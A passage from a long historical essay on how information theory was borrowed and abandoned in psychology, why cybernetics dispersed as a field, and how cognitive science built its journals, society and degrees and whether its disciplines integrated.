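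The word "capacity" caused a less obvious problem, because it came with real measurements. In Shannon's theory, a line's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry messages with as few errors as the engineer likes. Reaching that rate generally takes a very good code, long messages and a delay while the receiver decodes them. Pollack's listeners heard one tone and named it. Their 2.5 bits was a real ceiling on their performance in that task, but Shannon's theorem doesn't imply the same ceiling under other conditions. In *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of these applications, Laming (2010) lists infinitely long messages among the theory's assumptions and complains that psychologists still say "capacity" and "encoding" long after the words lost their technical meaning.

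Donald Laming had learned this partly from his own work. In 1952 W. E. Hick proposed that people's reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, as it would if they processed a fixed number of bits per second. Choosing among eight lights involves 3 bits and choosing between two involves 1, so the choice itself should take three times as long with eight lights. Early data fitted the rule well, and in 1968 Laming published a book that developed an information theory of reaction times. He later wrote of the theory, "This idea does not work", and said that further unpublished results showed it to be hopeless.

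### Why most psychologists gave it up

In 2003, Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had seen the enthusiasm for information theory at first hand, explained why it declined. As Harré quotes him, Luce thought the most important reason was that the things a person chooses among in information theory are "absolutely neutral and lack any internal structure". The stimuli in psychology experiments nearly always have structure. Tones, for example, run from low to high, and some are closer together than others.

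The formula ignores how far apart the confused tones are. Suppose a second listener to the eight tones from earlier makes just as many mistakes as the first, but confuses tone 1 with tone 5, tone 5 with tone 2, tone 2 with tone 6, and so on through 3, 7, 4 and 8. Every mistake is three or four tones out, and a psychologist would find this listener's hearing very odd. Yet this listener also transmits exactly 2.19 bits, because the formula depends only on how often each answer goes with each tone, and swapping the labels around doesn't change the result.

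Real listeners are like the first one. Laming reproduces a table of results from an experiment with ten loudness levels, two decibels apart. Of the 1,720 answers, 822 are wrong. In 702 of these the listener chose an adjacent level, and in only eight was the answer more than two levels out. Answers also depend on the previous tone, especially when the two tones are close together. A theory of hearing has to explain these patterns, which are lost when the results are reduced to a single number of bits. Miller had valued bits because they let him compare tones with the taste of salt, but they make that comparison possible only by leaving out what is particular to each.

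Luce's explanation is persuasive but may not be the only one. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a 2020 conference abstract, also mentions that it is difficult to connect uncertainty with whether an outcome is good or bad for the person. If a patient is equally uncertain about the results of a cancer test and a cold test, the entropy is the same for both.

*Paradigm versus praxis* (Nizami, 2013) makes a more radical objection. In Shannon's system the receiver gets the same kind of symbols the sender sent, but in these experiments a physical intensity goes in and a category label comes out. Nizami concludes that the calculation doesn't measure transmitted information at all. This seems too strong, since the formula works for any two variables as long as we know how often each pair of values occurs together. He argues more convincingly that listeners compare each tone with their memory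 of the earlier ones, so the "noise" is probably largely in memory and not in the senses. That would explain why spreading Pollack's tones further apart made so little difference.

If the ceiling is partly a matter of memory, practice might raise it. *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) reports that it can. After about ten hours of practice, 22 of the 58 participants had passed nine stimuli, the top of Miller's range, and the best result was 17.5 tones, or a little over 4 bits. *Increasing Capacity* (Dodds and colleagues, 2011) reports gains for the frequency of tones and the angle of lines, but not for loudness. A ceiling that some people can raise in two weeks, for some kinds of stimulus, is not much like the fixed capacity of a telephone line.

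Information theory avoids most of these objections when it is used only to analyse data. In 1954 the psychologist William McGill pointed out that its tools are useful for this whether or not we believe a person is a communication system. Transmitted information is then just a measure of how closely answers depend on stimuli, much like a correlation. Harré relies partly on this use when he argues that Luce's and Laming's concerns are less insurmountable than they suggest, and he notes that neuroscientists have taken up information theory far more widely than psychologists. But Luce was attacking the claim that the theory explains behaviour, and a statistic can summarise a listener's behaviour well without explaining it.

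### Putting the structure back

The more direct reply to Luce comes from rate-distortion theory, another part of Shannon's work, which deals with messages that the sender cannot transmit perfectly. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* (2021) gives the example of sending a picture of a zebra over a line too limited to carry all of it. The sender needs a distortion function, or cost function, that specifies how bad each kind of error is, and then looks for the encoding that does the least damage within the line's limit. With such a function, the two listeners above are no longer equal, because mistaking tone 1 for tone 5 can count as a worse error than mistaking it for tone 2.

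Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, used this theory to explain a regularity that the psychologist Roger Shepard had described. The more different two stimuli seem, the less likely people are to treat one as the other, and the likelihood falls off exponentially. Chris Sims showed that any system which keeps the cost of its errors as low as its limited capacity allows will behave this way. In the simplest case, the strength of generalization is

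*G* = exp(*sL*)

where *L* is the cost of confusing the two stimuli and *s* is a negative number tied to how much information the system can carry. With *s* = −1, a cost of 1 gives 0.37 and a cost of 2 gives 0.14. With more capacity *s* might be −2, and the same costs give 0.14 and 0.02, so confusions die away faster.

The formula closely fitted nine published experiments on subjects including taste, colour and loudness. But Sims estimated the costs from the same confusions he was fitting, which weakens this evidence. A better test used data that Miller and Patricia Nicely published in 1955, on people identifying consonants through six levels of background noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information available but doesn't change how bad each error is. This let him predict how steeply the curve should fall at each noise level without adjusting any parameters, and his predictions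 were close. In another experiment, people lost more points for overestimating loudness than for underestimating it. The costs Sims inferred were clearly lopsided in that condition, but not when the penalties were equal.

He also found the exponential pattern in JPEG, the image compression format. This supports his claim that the law applies to efficient systems in general, but it also means we learn little about how people's brains produce the law from finding it in people.

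Other researchers have applied the same theory to equally specific problems. In *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, Jakob and Gershman (2023) ask how a neural circuit could best use a limited capacity. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models how knowledge changes when each learner can pass on only part of it to the next. These researchers have to specify the input, which errors matter and how much, and a critic can challenge each choice. The psychologists of the 1950s could calculate a capacity without making most of those choices.

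### Three checks on a borrowed idea

The successes and failures of information theory in psychology suggest three questions to ask when any field borrows an idea:

1. Is the idea stated as a claim that can fail in the new field?
2. Do its assumptions hold there?
3. Has anyone tested it there?

The loose talk that annoyed Pierce fails the first question, and the others aren't worth asking until someone restates it. The claim that memory holds a fixed number of bits passes the first question easily. It had also been tested and found to be false.

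The second question is easier to forget, because reliable data can hide a bad assumption. Pollack measured the 2.5 bits carefully, and similar experiments gave similar results. Someone who asked only whether the claim was testable and tested might have accepted "channel capacity" along with the number. A critic can see the problem only by knowing that Shannon's theorem depends on long coded messages and that his formula treats all errors alike. But a critic who knows only the mathematics can't say whether people remember words as well as digits, so a borrowed idea usually needs critics from both fields.

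The hypothesis that memory holds a fixed amount of information failed, but it was still worth borrowing. Psychologists already knew that people could repeat about seven digits, and without information theory, a span of five words would have looked like much the same result. Counting in bits showed that the words carried more than twice as much information as the digits, which a fixed capacity could not explain. Miller's work on chunks and recoding began with that discrepancy.

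## Why cybernetics dispersed

Psychologists could drop information theory without doing it much harm, because engineers kept using and teaching it. Cybernetics had no comparable discipline to sustain it. Its founders hoped to create one, but most of the people who took up their ideas worked in other fields and called their work something else.

Historians and former members have proposed at least six explanations for why cybernetics dispersed: universities offered few degrees and posts in it, it depended on a handful of people, its patrons left, AI competed with it, enthusiasts oversold it, and it was too general to hold together. All six are partly true. To judge how much each mattered, we can check whether it came early enough to cause the decline, and whether other groups had the same problem and survived.

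### Two declines

The dates depend on what we count as the end. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, considers the movement dead by 1954. By 1951 Wiener and von Neumann had left the Macy conferences for good, and the series ended two years later. But Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, writes that the field "slowly dissolved" during the 1970s. Both can be right, because the founders' circle broke up in the early 1950s, and the laboratory, journal and society that other people then built got into trouble about twenty years later.

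| Date | What began | What ended or shrank |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | The Ratio Club, a British cybernetics group | |
| 1951 | | Wiener breaks with McCulloch's group |
| 1953 | | The Macy conferences |
| 1955 | John McCarthy coins "artificial intelligence" | |
| 1958 | The Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois | The Ratio Club |
| 1964 | The American Society for Cybernetics | |
| 1970s | | The Illinois laboratory closes, and the society loses its journal and stops meeting for some years |
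| 1987 | | The society narrows its focus, and membership falls to about 100 |

The founders' circle broke up before AI had a name, so AI can't have caused the breakup. A quarrel in 1951 is also a poor explanation for a laboratory closing in the 1970s.

### The quarrel of 1951

McCulloch gave up a permanent professorship in Chicago to lead a well-funded group at MIT, where Wiener taught. Soon after, in 1951, two of the group's younger members, Walter Pitts and Jerome Lettvin, sent Wiener a jokingly pompous letter about their new equipment. Wiener replied by telegram that he was ending all connection with their projects. He also stopped speaking to McCulloch, and the break was permanent.

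Malapi-Nelson takes the story behind the break from a biography of Wiener by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman. The night before the letter arrived, Wiener's wife had told him that young men in McCulloch's circle had seduced their daughter. Malapi-Nelson treats the accusation as an invention by Wiener's wife, who disliked his friends. Lettvin learned of it about ten years later, from Rosenblueth. The explanation therefore comes partly from Lettvin, whom the break had hurt badly, though nobody doubts that the break happened.

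The quarrel did real damage. Pitts burned his doctoral research on three-dimensional neural networks and began drinking heavily. Oliver Selfridge, another young member, thought the quarrel had wrecked cybernetics, because its inventor, Norbert Wiener, was right there and there was "no interaction at all with Norbert".

But the British group declined at almost the same time without such a quarrel. The Ratio Club brought together engineers, mathematicians and physiologists, and its members included Alan Turing and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Attendance began to fall after 1952. The club met four times in 1953, three times in 1954 and twice in 1955, and held a last reunion in 1958. The historians Husbands and Holland, whom Malapi-Nelson cites, mention the cost of travel and the late journeys home. They think it mattered more that the meetings had lost their excitement because cybernetics had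 become fairly mainstream. The American circle might have drifted apart for the same reason, even if Wiener and McCulloch had stayed friends.

### What patrons paid for

When the Macy Foundation stopped sponsoring conferences, the group lost its meeting place, but there was still money for research. McCulloch's laboratory at MIT had plenty, and a National Science Foundation grant later helped start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. The end of the Macy conferences reasonably explains why the founders stopped arguing with one another, but not why cybernetics failed to become a discipline in the 1960s.

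By then the leading American centre was the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy proceedings, founded it, and most of its money came from the military. Its researchers built analogue neural computers and machines for processing speech and images, and they studied the mathematics of self-organising systems. Ashby moved there from England after being invited at a 1961 conference.

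In the early 1970s the Mansfield Amendment cut off military funding for research that served no military mission. According to Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, this ended the laboratory's government funding. Sources disagree about when the laboratory closed. Malapi-Nelson gives 1970 and blames lack of funds and von Foerster's retirement, but von Foerster didn't retire until 1976. Asaro gives 1974, and Umpleby cites a history of the laboratory that runs to 1976. If it stayed open until then, it continued for several years after the cut, and the retirement may have mattered as much as the money.

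AI researchers also had trouble with their funders at about this time. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of AI and computer science in Communications of the ACM, reports that by the early 1970s broken promises had made military and government sponsors reluctant to continue some of the best-known AI projects. But Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University had set up computer science departments in 1965, with AI researchers among their leading figures. A professor there who lost a grant still had a salary, students and courses to teach. Illinois, by contrast, had no cybernetics department that would need to replace von Foerster.

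### Few degrees, and why

Umpleby thinks the field never united because its members never agreed on fundamentals, but he also cites this lack of permanent places. A few American universities set up cybernetics programmes, but these usually closed when their founders retired or died. He argues that later researchers therefore kept reinventing the field's ideas. His example is the work on complex systems around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, whose authors rarely refer to cybernetics. He also suggests that people in established disciplines often see a field that crosses their borders as a threat.

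Hostility from other disciplines can't fully explain why cybernetics dispersed, because computer science started out in much the same position. Its first professors came from mathematics, electrical engineering and other fields. Newell and Simon, two of the founders of AI, worked in a business school. Four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computer science's main prize, were AI researchers, and none of the four had a computer science degree.

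Early computer scientists had a large advantage because universities already owned computers, and the people who ran them had skills that others wanted to learn, such as writing compilers and doing numerical analysis. The first computer science programmes built their courses from these skills. A cybernetics department would have had to combine control mathematics from engineering, experiments from physiology and interviews from family therapy, and it isn't obvious what skills all its graduates would have shared.

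The shortage of degrees was partly a result of the field's other problems, but it also made them worse, because a programme without a department could close when one person retired.

### McCarthy chooses another name

In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

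McCarthy's first objection to cybernetics was technical. An analogue feedback device works with a continuously varying quantity, such as a voltage that rises with the error. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to write programs for digital computers, which could manipulate symbols and follow rules. By his account, none of Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby or MacKay saw programming as the key to machine intelligence, although Turing had made the case for it in 1950.

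McCarthy was writing some thirty years after the event. In the same review, he criticizes historians for guessing when they could have consulted old grant proposals and memoranda, and we should be just as careful about relying on his memory. But Umpleby also describes a split at the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, for which McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence". The people who wanted to understand the brain and the people who wanted to write useful programs went separate ways and had little to do with each other afterwards.

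It is less clear that AI took cybernetics' money. McCarthy credits AI's good fortune largely to ARPA, a defence research agency the government had created with new funds. J. C. R. Licklider, who had presented his speech experiments to the Macy group, ran ARPA's computing office and regarded AI as relevant to defence. ARPA hardly consulted the scientific establishment, so the early AI laboratories did not have to compete with older fields for grants.

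The competition was more direct by 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. They proved that certain simple networks of artificial neurons could not perform some important computations. The Open University's *Conclusion*, from a course on AI and cybernetics, blames the book for stopping most neural computing research for fifteen years. It also quotes Papert's later admission that some hostility lay behind the work and that "Money was at stake".

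This is good evidence that AI researchers pushed aside one branch of cybernetics, the modelling of brains, during the 1960s and 1970s. But they did not compete with family therapists, management theorists or anthropologists, whose kinds of cybernetics did not become university disciplines either.

### Overselling and generality

Wiener worried about exaggerated hopes from the beginning. In *Cybernetics* he wrote that friends who expected the new ideas to cure society's problems showed "an excessive optimism". According to a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, the historian Ronald Kline argues in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) that popularity diluted and distorted the subject. This popularity also made many of the stricter scientists suspicious.

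Yet AI was oversold at least as badly as cybernetics. In early 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. AI researchers suffered for such promises in the 1970s but kept their departments. Overselling probably drove some good people away from cybernetics, but McCarthy, who had every incentive to mention it, did not list it among his reasons for dropping the name.

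Some cyberneticians have blamed the field's dispersal on the generality of its aims. In *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1992), Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen observed that researchers in the newer fields worked on specific applications such as expert systems or psychotherapy, while cyberneticians "stubbornly stick to their objective of building general, domain independent theories". They thought such theories risked becoming too abstract to test on a concrete problem.

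Malapi-Nelson traces a similar difficulty to the idea of a machine. Ashby stretched the idea to cover learning and adaptation, and von Neumann moved from physical models of the brain towards abstract automata, which are not tied to any particular material. When more things count as machines, we learn less about the brain by calling it one.

A field can be general and still survive, though. Statistics is at least as general as cybernetics, and many universities have departments of it, because a statistician can show a biologist how to analyse an experiment. Information theory, also general, outlasted cybernetics. David Auerbach, reviewing Kline's book in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this to information theory being a technical framework with definite equations, while cybernetics was a looser programme. Cyberneticians had useful techniques, but no single set that they all shared.

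### Kline's disunity

Kline argues that the word "cybernetics" meant different things to different groups from the start, so there was never one cybernetics that later fell apart. Benjamin Peters, in a review of *The Cybernetics Moment*, describes the overall picture as one of disunity. Comparing what different members were trying to produce makes the claim easier to assess.

For Wiener and the engineers, a good result was a better method of prediction or control. They wanted to separate a signal from noise and use it to predict where an aircraft would be in twenty seconds.

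Ashby wanted to explain how living things adapt. In 1947 he built the homeostat, a machine made of four connected electrical units. If a disturbance pushed one of its essential quantities out of the permitted range, the machine changed its own settings at random until it found a combination that brought the quantity back. This was an ingenious model of an animal learning to cope with new surroundings, but it would have been little use for aiming anti-aircraft guns, because the aircraft would be gone before the random search finished.

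Margaret Mead said in 1968 that she and her colleagues had wanted a language precise enough for complex human problems and abstract enough to cross between disciplines. They had expected to use it for real interdisciplinary research, but "the whole thing fragmented," she said.

These aims are compatible, but each needs its own test, and success at one does not help with the others. By 1987, definitions of cybernetics ranged from a general theory of regulation to "the art of constructing defensible metaphors".

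Kline also describes boundary work, the sociologists' term for arguing over what belongs to a field. According to *Reviews of Recent Publications* (2019), he shows that cyberneticians distinguished their subject from information theory and general systems theory, and split it into specialities such as medical and management cybernetics. Even the Macy group changed its main topic from feedback to the measurement of information after about 1949.

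Members' disagreement about the subject helps explain where they went, but not when they left, because they disagreed as much in 1946 as in 1976. Its effects are visible in the four research traditions that Umpleby says came out of the original group. Turing's and von Neumann's work became part of computer science, and Wiener's part of electrical engineering. McCulloch's questions about the brain and mind led to "second-order cybernetics", the study of how observers form part of the systems they describe. Bateson's and Mead's interests continued in family therapy and the social sciences.

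The American Society for Cybernetics had the same divisions. In the 1970s it lost an arbitration with the publisher of its journal, and the journal kept printing mostly engineering papers while the society's members were turning to biology and social science. At one point a feud among the officers also led to a rival organisation in Philadelphia. The two groups later reunited, and the society usually had fewer than 400 members. After it decided in 1987 to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, membership fell to about 100.

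### The Soviet comparison

Cybernetics in the Soviet Union had much of what the American field lacked, but it began badly. History News Network's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* recounts that in May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked the American fascination with thinking machines and scorned Wiener. After Stalin's death the official attitude reversed. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how science and engineering became new cultural icons in Soviet society in the late 1950s.

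In October 1961, in time for a Communist Party congress, a group of mathematicians, economists, linguists and others published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Gerovitch notes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* how many applications the volume proposed. Some Soviet planners hoped that cybernetics would give them the theory to run a centrally planned economy, and the state funded the field generously through an official umbrella organisation.

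Official Soviet support made the word "cybernetics" popular without settling what it meant. By the 1960s it had become a buzzword among ambitious scientists, according to the Wikipedia article *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*. The main practical project, a national computer network for managing the economy, was never built, largely because rival parts of the administration would not work together. Reformers had hoped that computers would change how the state worked, but officials used them to preserve the existing hierarchy.

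The Soviet case weakens the view that money and official standing would have been enough to save American cybernetics. McCarthy's new name and the quarrel at MIT are also poor explanations for what happened in Moscow. The comparison has limits, because an American university department could have succeeded without reforming a planned economy. Still, it suggests that institutions can keep a vague subject going without making it more precise.

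The Soviet programme also helped to create the American society. Officials in Washington, who had recently worried about a "missile gap", began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". Auerbach writes that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) created the society for this reason. Umpleby describes a lunch club with members from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and elsewhere. Either way, the society's founders were not mainly trying to continue the Macy conferences, which had ended eleven years earlier.

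### Absorbed rather than defeated

Many people sympathetic to cybernetics deny that it failed. Whitaker (2003), in *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond*, a history for the American Society for Cybernetics, asks whether the field was "Cursed by Success". He quotes the view that its mathematics turned into the study of dynamical systems, its work on communication into informatics, and its prosthetics into robotics. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy treats cybernetics as the precursor of AI and cognitive science, and by the Society's account, he sees both as "unfaithfully-derived" from it. On this reading, cognitive scientists continued the project of explaining the mind as a mechanism but forgot or disowned the people who began it.

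The case is strongest for neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron influenced both later neural networks and the design of the computer. When von Neumann described the modern computer in 1945, he called its logical components neurons, and we still call its store a memory. McCarthy, who had no wish to give cybernetics credit, reports that Minsky denied any influence from Wiener or von Neumann but acknowledged McCulloch and Pitts. Neural networks now dominate AI. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who remarked in 2018 that Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to prevail under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence".

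The claim is weaker for control engineering, because cybernetics borrowed much from it. Harry Nyquist published his theory of feedback in 1932, and engineers had a textbook treatment of self-correcting machines by 1945, two years before Wiener's circle settled on the name cybernetics. The cyberneticians took feedback to physiologists and anthropologists, but engineers would have kept using it even if the Macy conferences had never been held.

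Cybernetics may also have dispersed partly because established departments absorbed its members. A cybernetician who could design control systems or program computers could get a good job in an engineering or computer science department, and so had little reason to fight for a new department. People whose work fitted nowhere else had more reason to stay, which may be why the American Society for Cybernetics came to focus on second-order cybernetics.

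The original general claim, that machines, animals and societies control themselves in the same way, was harder to fit into an existing discipline. Control engineers could test feedback in machines and physiologists could test it in bodies, but after the dispersal hardly anyone had the job of checking whether a family therapist meant the same thing by "feedback" as engineers or physiologists did.

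### What still carries the name

Several organisations still use the word "cybernetics" in their names, including the American Society for Cybernetics and the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, an international body of engineers. The American society's former journal continued as *Cybernetics and Systems*. Outside these groups, the word is obscure. *What Cybernetics Actually Is (And Why It Matters Now)* (Tuddenham, 2026), an enthusiast's introduction, concedes that almost nobody knows the field's name.

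The School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU) is closer to the kind of institution the American founders lacked, with its own academic staff and doctoral students. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper Woroni, reported 28 academics and 15 PhD students. The newspaper amended the article in January 2026 and apologised for not putting its claims about staff-to-student ratios in context, so the numbers alone don't show that the school is badly run. The school has also had substantial budget cuts, as have many other parts of the university.

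ANU proposed in its *VC's staff update* to rename its College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics the College of Systems and Society. The college now has that name, which drops the word "cybernetics", although the ANU Fenner School's website still listed the School of Cybernetics as part of the college in October 2026.

### Which causes hold up

The best-supported cause is that cyberneticians had no common body of skills to teach and examine. They lacked one from the start, which helps to explain why they founded few lasting programmes even when there was money. Computer scientists came from just as many disciplines, but they had such skills to teach. The Soviet case also supports this explanation, but more weakly, because so much else was different there.

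The shortage of permanent posts is the next strongest explanation. It is probably why the loss of one grant or one founder did so much harm in the 1970s. There is good evidence that competition from AI hurt brain modelling in the 1960s and 1970s, but little evidence that it hurt the rest of cybernetics. Wiener's quarrel and the end of the Macy meetings hastened the break-up of the founders' circle, but the Ratio Club's decline suggests that the circle might not have lasted much longer anyway. Overselling is the weakest explanation, since AI researchers made equally large promises and kept their departments.

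## How cognitive science built institutions, and whether its disciplines joined

Cognitive science acquired most of the institutions that cybernetics lacked, and it still has them. If a shortage of permanent posts helped to scatter the cyberneticians, a field with its own journal, society and degrees should have had a better chance of bringing its disciplines together. Researchers have counted departments, citations, co-authors and words to find out whether it did, and their answers differ widely.

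### From a Harvard centre to a society

In 1960 George Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. According to Gentner, young psychologists there talked about the mind with the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. They also met European psychologists such as Jean Piaget, whose tradition had never accepted behaviourism, and came across Wiener's cybernetics and the new work on AI. The Macy group was equally varied, but its members met only at conferences. The Harvard centre gave people somewhere to work between conversations, and it reached some of them early in their careers. Cybernetics had a similar workplace in the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois, but it did not outlast its founder's time there.

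In the doctoral thesis *Cross-Disciplinarity in Cognitive Science*, Alaşehir (2024) dates the field's first official programme to 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced one. The Macy Foundation had sponsored one group's meetings, but the Sloan Foundation supported a field by name, which gave researchers outside the founders' circle a reason to call their work cognitive science.

The committee behind the foundation's 1978 report drew the field as a hexagon with a discipline at each corner, using solid lines for strong links and dashed lines for weak ones. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, point out that only psychology and linguistics had solid lines to the other disciplines. The six were therefore unequal even in 1978, although people now use the hexagon to show them as equal partners. Gentner's account of the early society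 also puts psychology and linguistics at the core, but adds AI.

Two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, and two psychologists, Allan Collins and Don Norman, had founded the journal a year earlier, in 1977. Collins complained in the first issue that existing journals were "fragmented along old disciplinary lines" and left people from different disciplines with no common place to talk. Three of the four founders then set up the society, and the journal became the society's own in 1980, with its fourth volume, according to *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012). The American Society for Cybernetics also had a journal, but lost it in the 1970s.

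Newcomers could also join cognitive science more easily. McCulloch's group invited its guests, and its members could keep out someone like Erik Erikson. The Cognitive Science Society took submissions for its journal and annual conference, whose proceedings go back to 1981, so an outsider could read one year's arguments and submit a paper the next. Reviewers still had to accept the paper, and their standards came to matter a great deal.

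Departments were harder to establish. Norman helped to start one at the University of California, San Diego, and other North American universities offer undergraduate degrees. But Núñez and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten people who published in the journal after 2000 belonged to a department or programme of cognitive science. Most held posts elsewhere, usually in psychology. These posts gave the field a kind of security that cybernetics never had. When a psychologist who studied memory retired, the psychology department would normally hire another psychologist, and there was a fair chance that the new one would study cognition too.

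### An assumption that left room for argument

The 1978 report gave the six disciplines a shared working assumption that thinking is computation over representations. A representation is something in the mind that stands for something else, as a mental map stands for the streets around a station. A computation is a procedure that turns some representations into others, such as working out a shortcut from the map.

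Early cognitive scientists mostly thought of representations as symbols that the mind combined by following rules, much as a computer program does. In the 1980s, researchers called connectionists instead modelled the mind as a network of simple units. Knowledge in such a network lies in the strengths of the connections between units, and the network may contain no explicit rules.

English past tenses became a famous test. Many children say "went" correctly for a while and then start saying "goed". Believers in rules say the child has discovered the rule "add -ed" and is applying it too widely. David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on pairs of verbs and past tenses, without giving it the rule, and it made similar mistakes because the regular pattern was so common in its training data. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected to such models more generally. Anyone who can understand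 "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind uses symbols, because both sentences are made of the same parts, but a network could in principle learn one sentence without the other.

The argument was bitter, and Gentner recalls "scathing dismissals" from both sides. But the journal printed connectionist papers and the conference accepted them, even though they contradicted what most of the founders believed. Both sides also thought the mind computed something, and they were trying to explain the same evidence, such as children saying "goed". The Macy group had no such shared evidence in its dispute about the unconscious.

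Neither side clearly won the argument over connectionism. Cheng, Foster and Lee (2022), in *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields*, sorted 59,384 cognitive science abstracts into topics by the words they used, and compared papers from before and after 2012, when neural networks revived in AI. Before 2012, 404 papers formed a topic on symbolic and connectionist approaches, but no topic corresponded to it afterwards. They suggest that the practical success of neural networks ended the debate, perhaps prematurely, since building a useful network doesn't by itself answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections.

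The shared assumption survived because it was loose. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which Gentner quotes, calls it "general enough to encompass the current range of thinking", including connectionism. Supporters of situated cognition held that thinking takes place partly in a person's surroundings, and supporters of embodied cognition held that the body shapes it. Both ideas conflicted with the original picture of symbols in the head, but the society heard them anyway. It is hard to say what finding would now show that thinking is not computation over representations, though a particular model of past tenses can certainly be refuted. The assumption is therefore weak as a testable claim, and it worked better as a way of deciding who belonged in the conversation.

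### The case that integration failed

Núñez and colleagues used four indicators to judge whether the disciplines had joined. The first two were the departments of the journal's authors and the citations between the journal and others in 2000, 2007 and 2014. The other two were the subjects in which cognitive science professors had earned their doctorates and what undergraduates study for a cognitive science degree in North America.

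A field that has become a discipline should do reasonably well on all four measures. Its authors should increasingly come from its own departments, its journals should cite one another, its professors should hold doctorates in the field, and its students should learn roughly the same things wherever they enroll. Núñez and colleagues found that (cognitive) psychology had largely taken over cognitive science's publications, and that cognitive science degrees showed a "striking lack of curricular consensus".

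The evidence from publications is easier to challenge, because a count of one society's journal can miss good cognitive science published elsewhere, such as an article on the nature of perception in a philosophy journal. Andrea Bender, who commented on the analysis from the perspective of anthropology, objected that affiliations are ambiguous and that it covered few kinds of publication. According to Alaşehir's summary, she also analysed titles and keywords in the society's second journal and found successful collaborations, though little anthropology.

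The finding about degrees is more troubling, because the lack of a common set of skills to teach had already hurt cybernetics. Cognitive science has degrees, but two graduates may have studied quite different subjects. Some variety is harmless, since a university with strong linguists will teach more linguistics. But if universities agreed on nothing, it would be hard for a professor or an employer to know what a graduate can do.

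### How many are psychologists

In *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998) found that psychology and computer science dominated both the society's journal and its conference. Psychology already led in the 1990s, but computer science was a strong second. Abburu and Mukherjee put their shares of journal affiliations at about 35% and 25%. Schunn and his colleagues also looked at people's training, methods and citations, and concluded that about 30–50% of recent work joined disciplines in some way.

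Gentner counted authors in the first two issues of the journal in 1978 and then at ten-year intervals. Psychologists' share of authors rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. Extending the trend, she predicted, not very seriously, that psychology would have taken over completely by 2038. Two issues a decade is a small sample, and a single special issue could shift the result, but psychology's share was similar or larger in later counts.

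The largest share comes from *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science* (Cooper, 2019), which used the disciplines authors named when they submitted papers. Gentner reports the figures as follows.

| Discipline named by the authors | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

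Abburu and Mukherjee give the earlier period as 2002–2008. The columns add up to more than 100% because authors could name several disciplines. Psychology's share fell slightly between the two periods, and the share of AI and computer science fell more. Richard Cooper was particularly worried by the apparent decline of computational methods, which had been one of the main things holding the field together.

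Gentner notes that many AI researchers now work in industry, on projects that don't require them to think about how cognition works. But she also thinks the journal and the conference were putting computer scientists off. Her first recommendation is that reviewers stop requiring every paper to include an experiment on human subjects. To satisfy some reviewers, a computer scientist with a good simulation of how people learn words would have to recruit participants and run a study, which many psychologists would have done anyway.

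Abburu and Mukherjee compared cognitive science with psychology, using 9,386 articles published between 2012 and 2022 in the society's journal and conference and in *Cognition*, another leading journal, and 3,410 articles from two general psychology journals. Psychology departments supplied 57% of first authors in the cognitive science journals, 50% at the conference, and 59% in the journal *Psychological Science*.

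The 57% figure is close to what we would expect from a journal entirely about psychology, since a leading psychology journal reaches only 59%. Many psychologists work in medical schools, business schools or departments with mixed names, which Abburu and Mukherjee deliberately left out of the psychology count. Computer science and linguistics departments each supplied only about a tenth of the first authors in the society's journal and conference.

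Their comparison of topics is less convincing. The ten most common keywords in the two groups of journals overlap heavily, with "attention", "memory" and "decision making" in both lists. But those ten make up only about 6% of all the keywords in the cognitive science journals, so the other 94% could differ substantially. They also took the lower density of links between keywords in cognitive science as a sign of fragmentation. However, density is the share of possible links that exist, so it has to fall as the number of keywords rises if each keyword has the same number of links. Each keyword had about eight links in every group, and the cognitive science groups had more keywords, so their density would be lower even without fragmentation.

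### Studies that find more mixing

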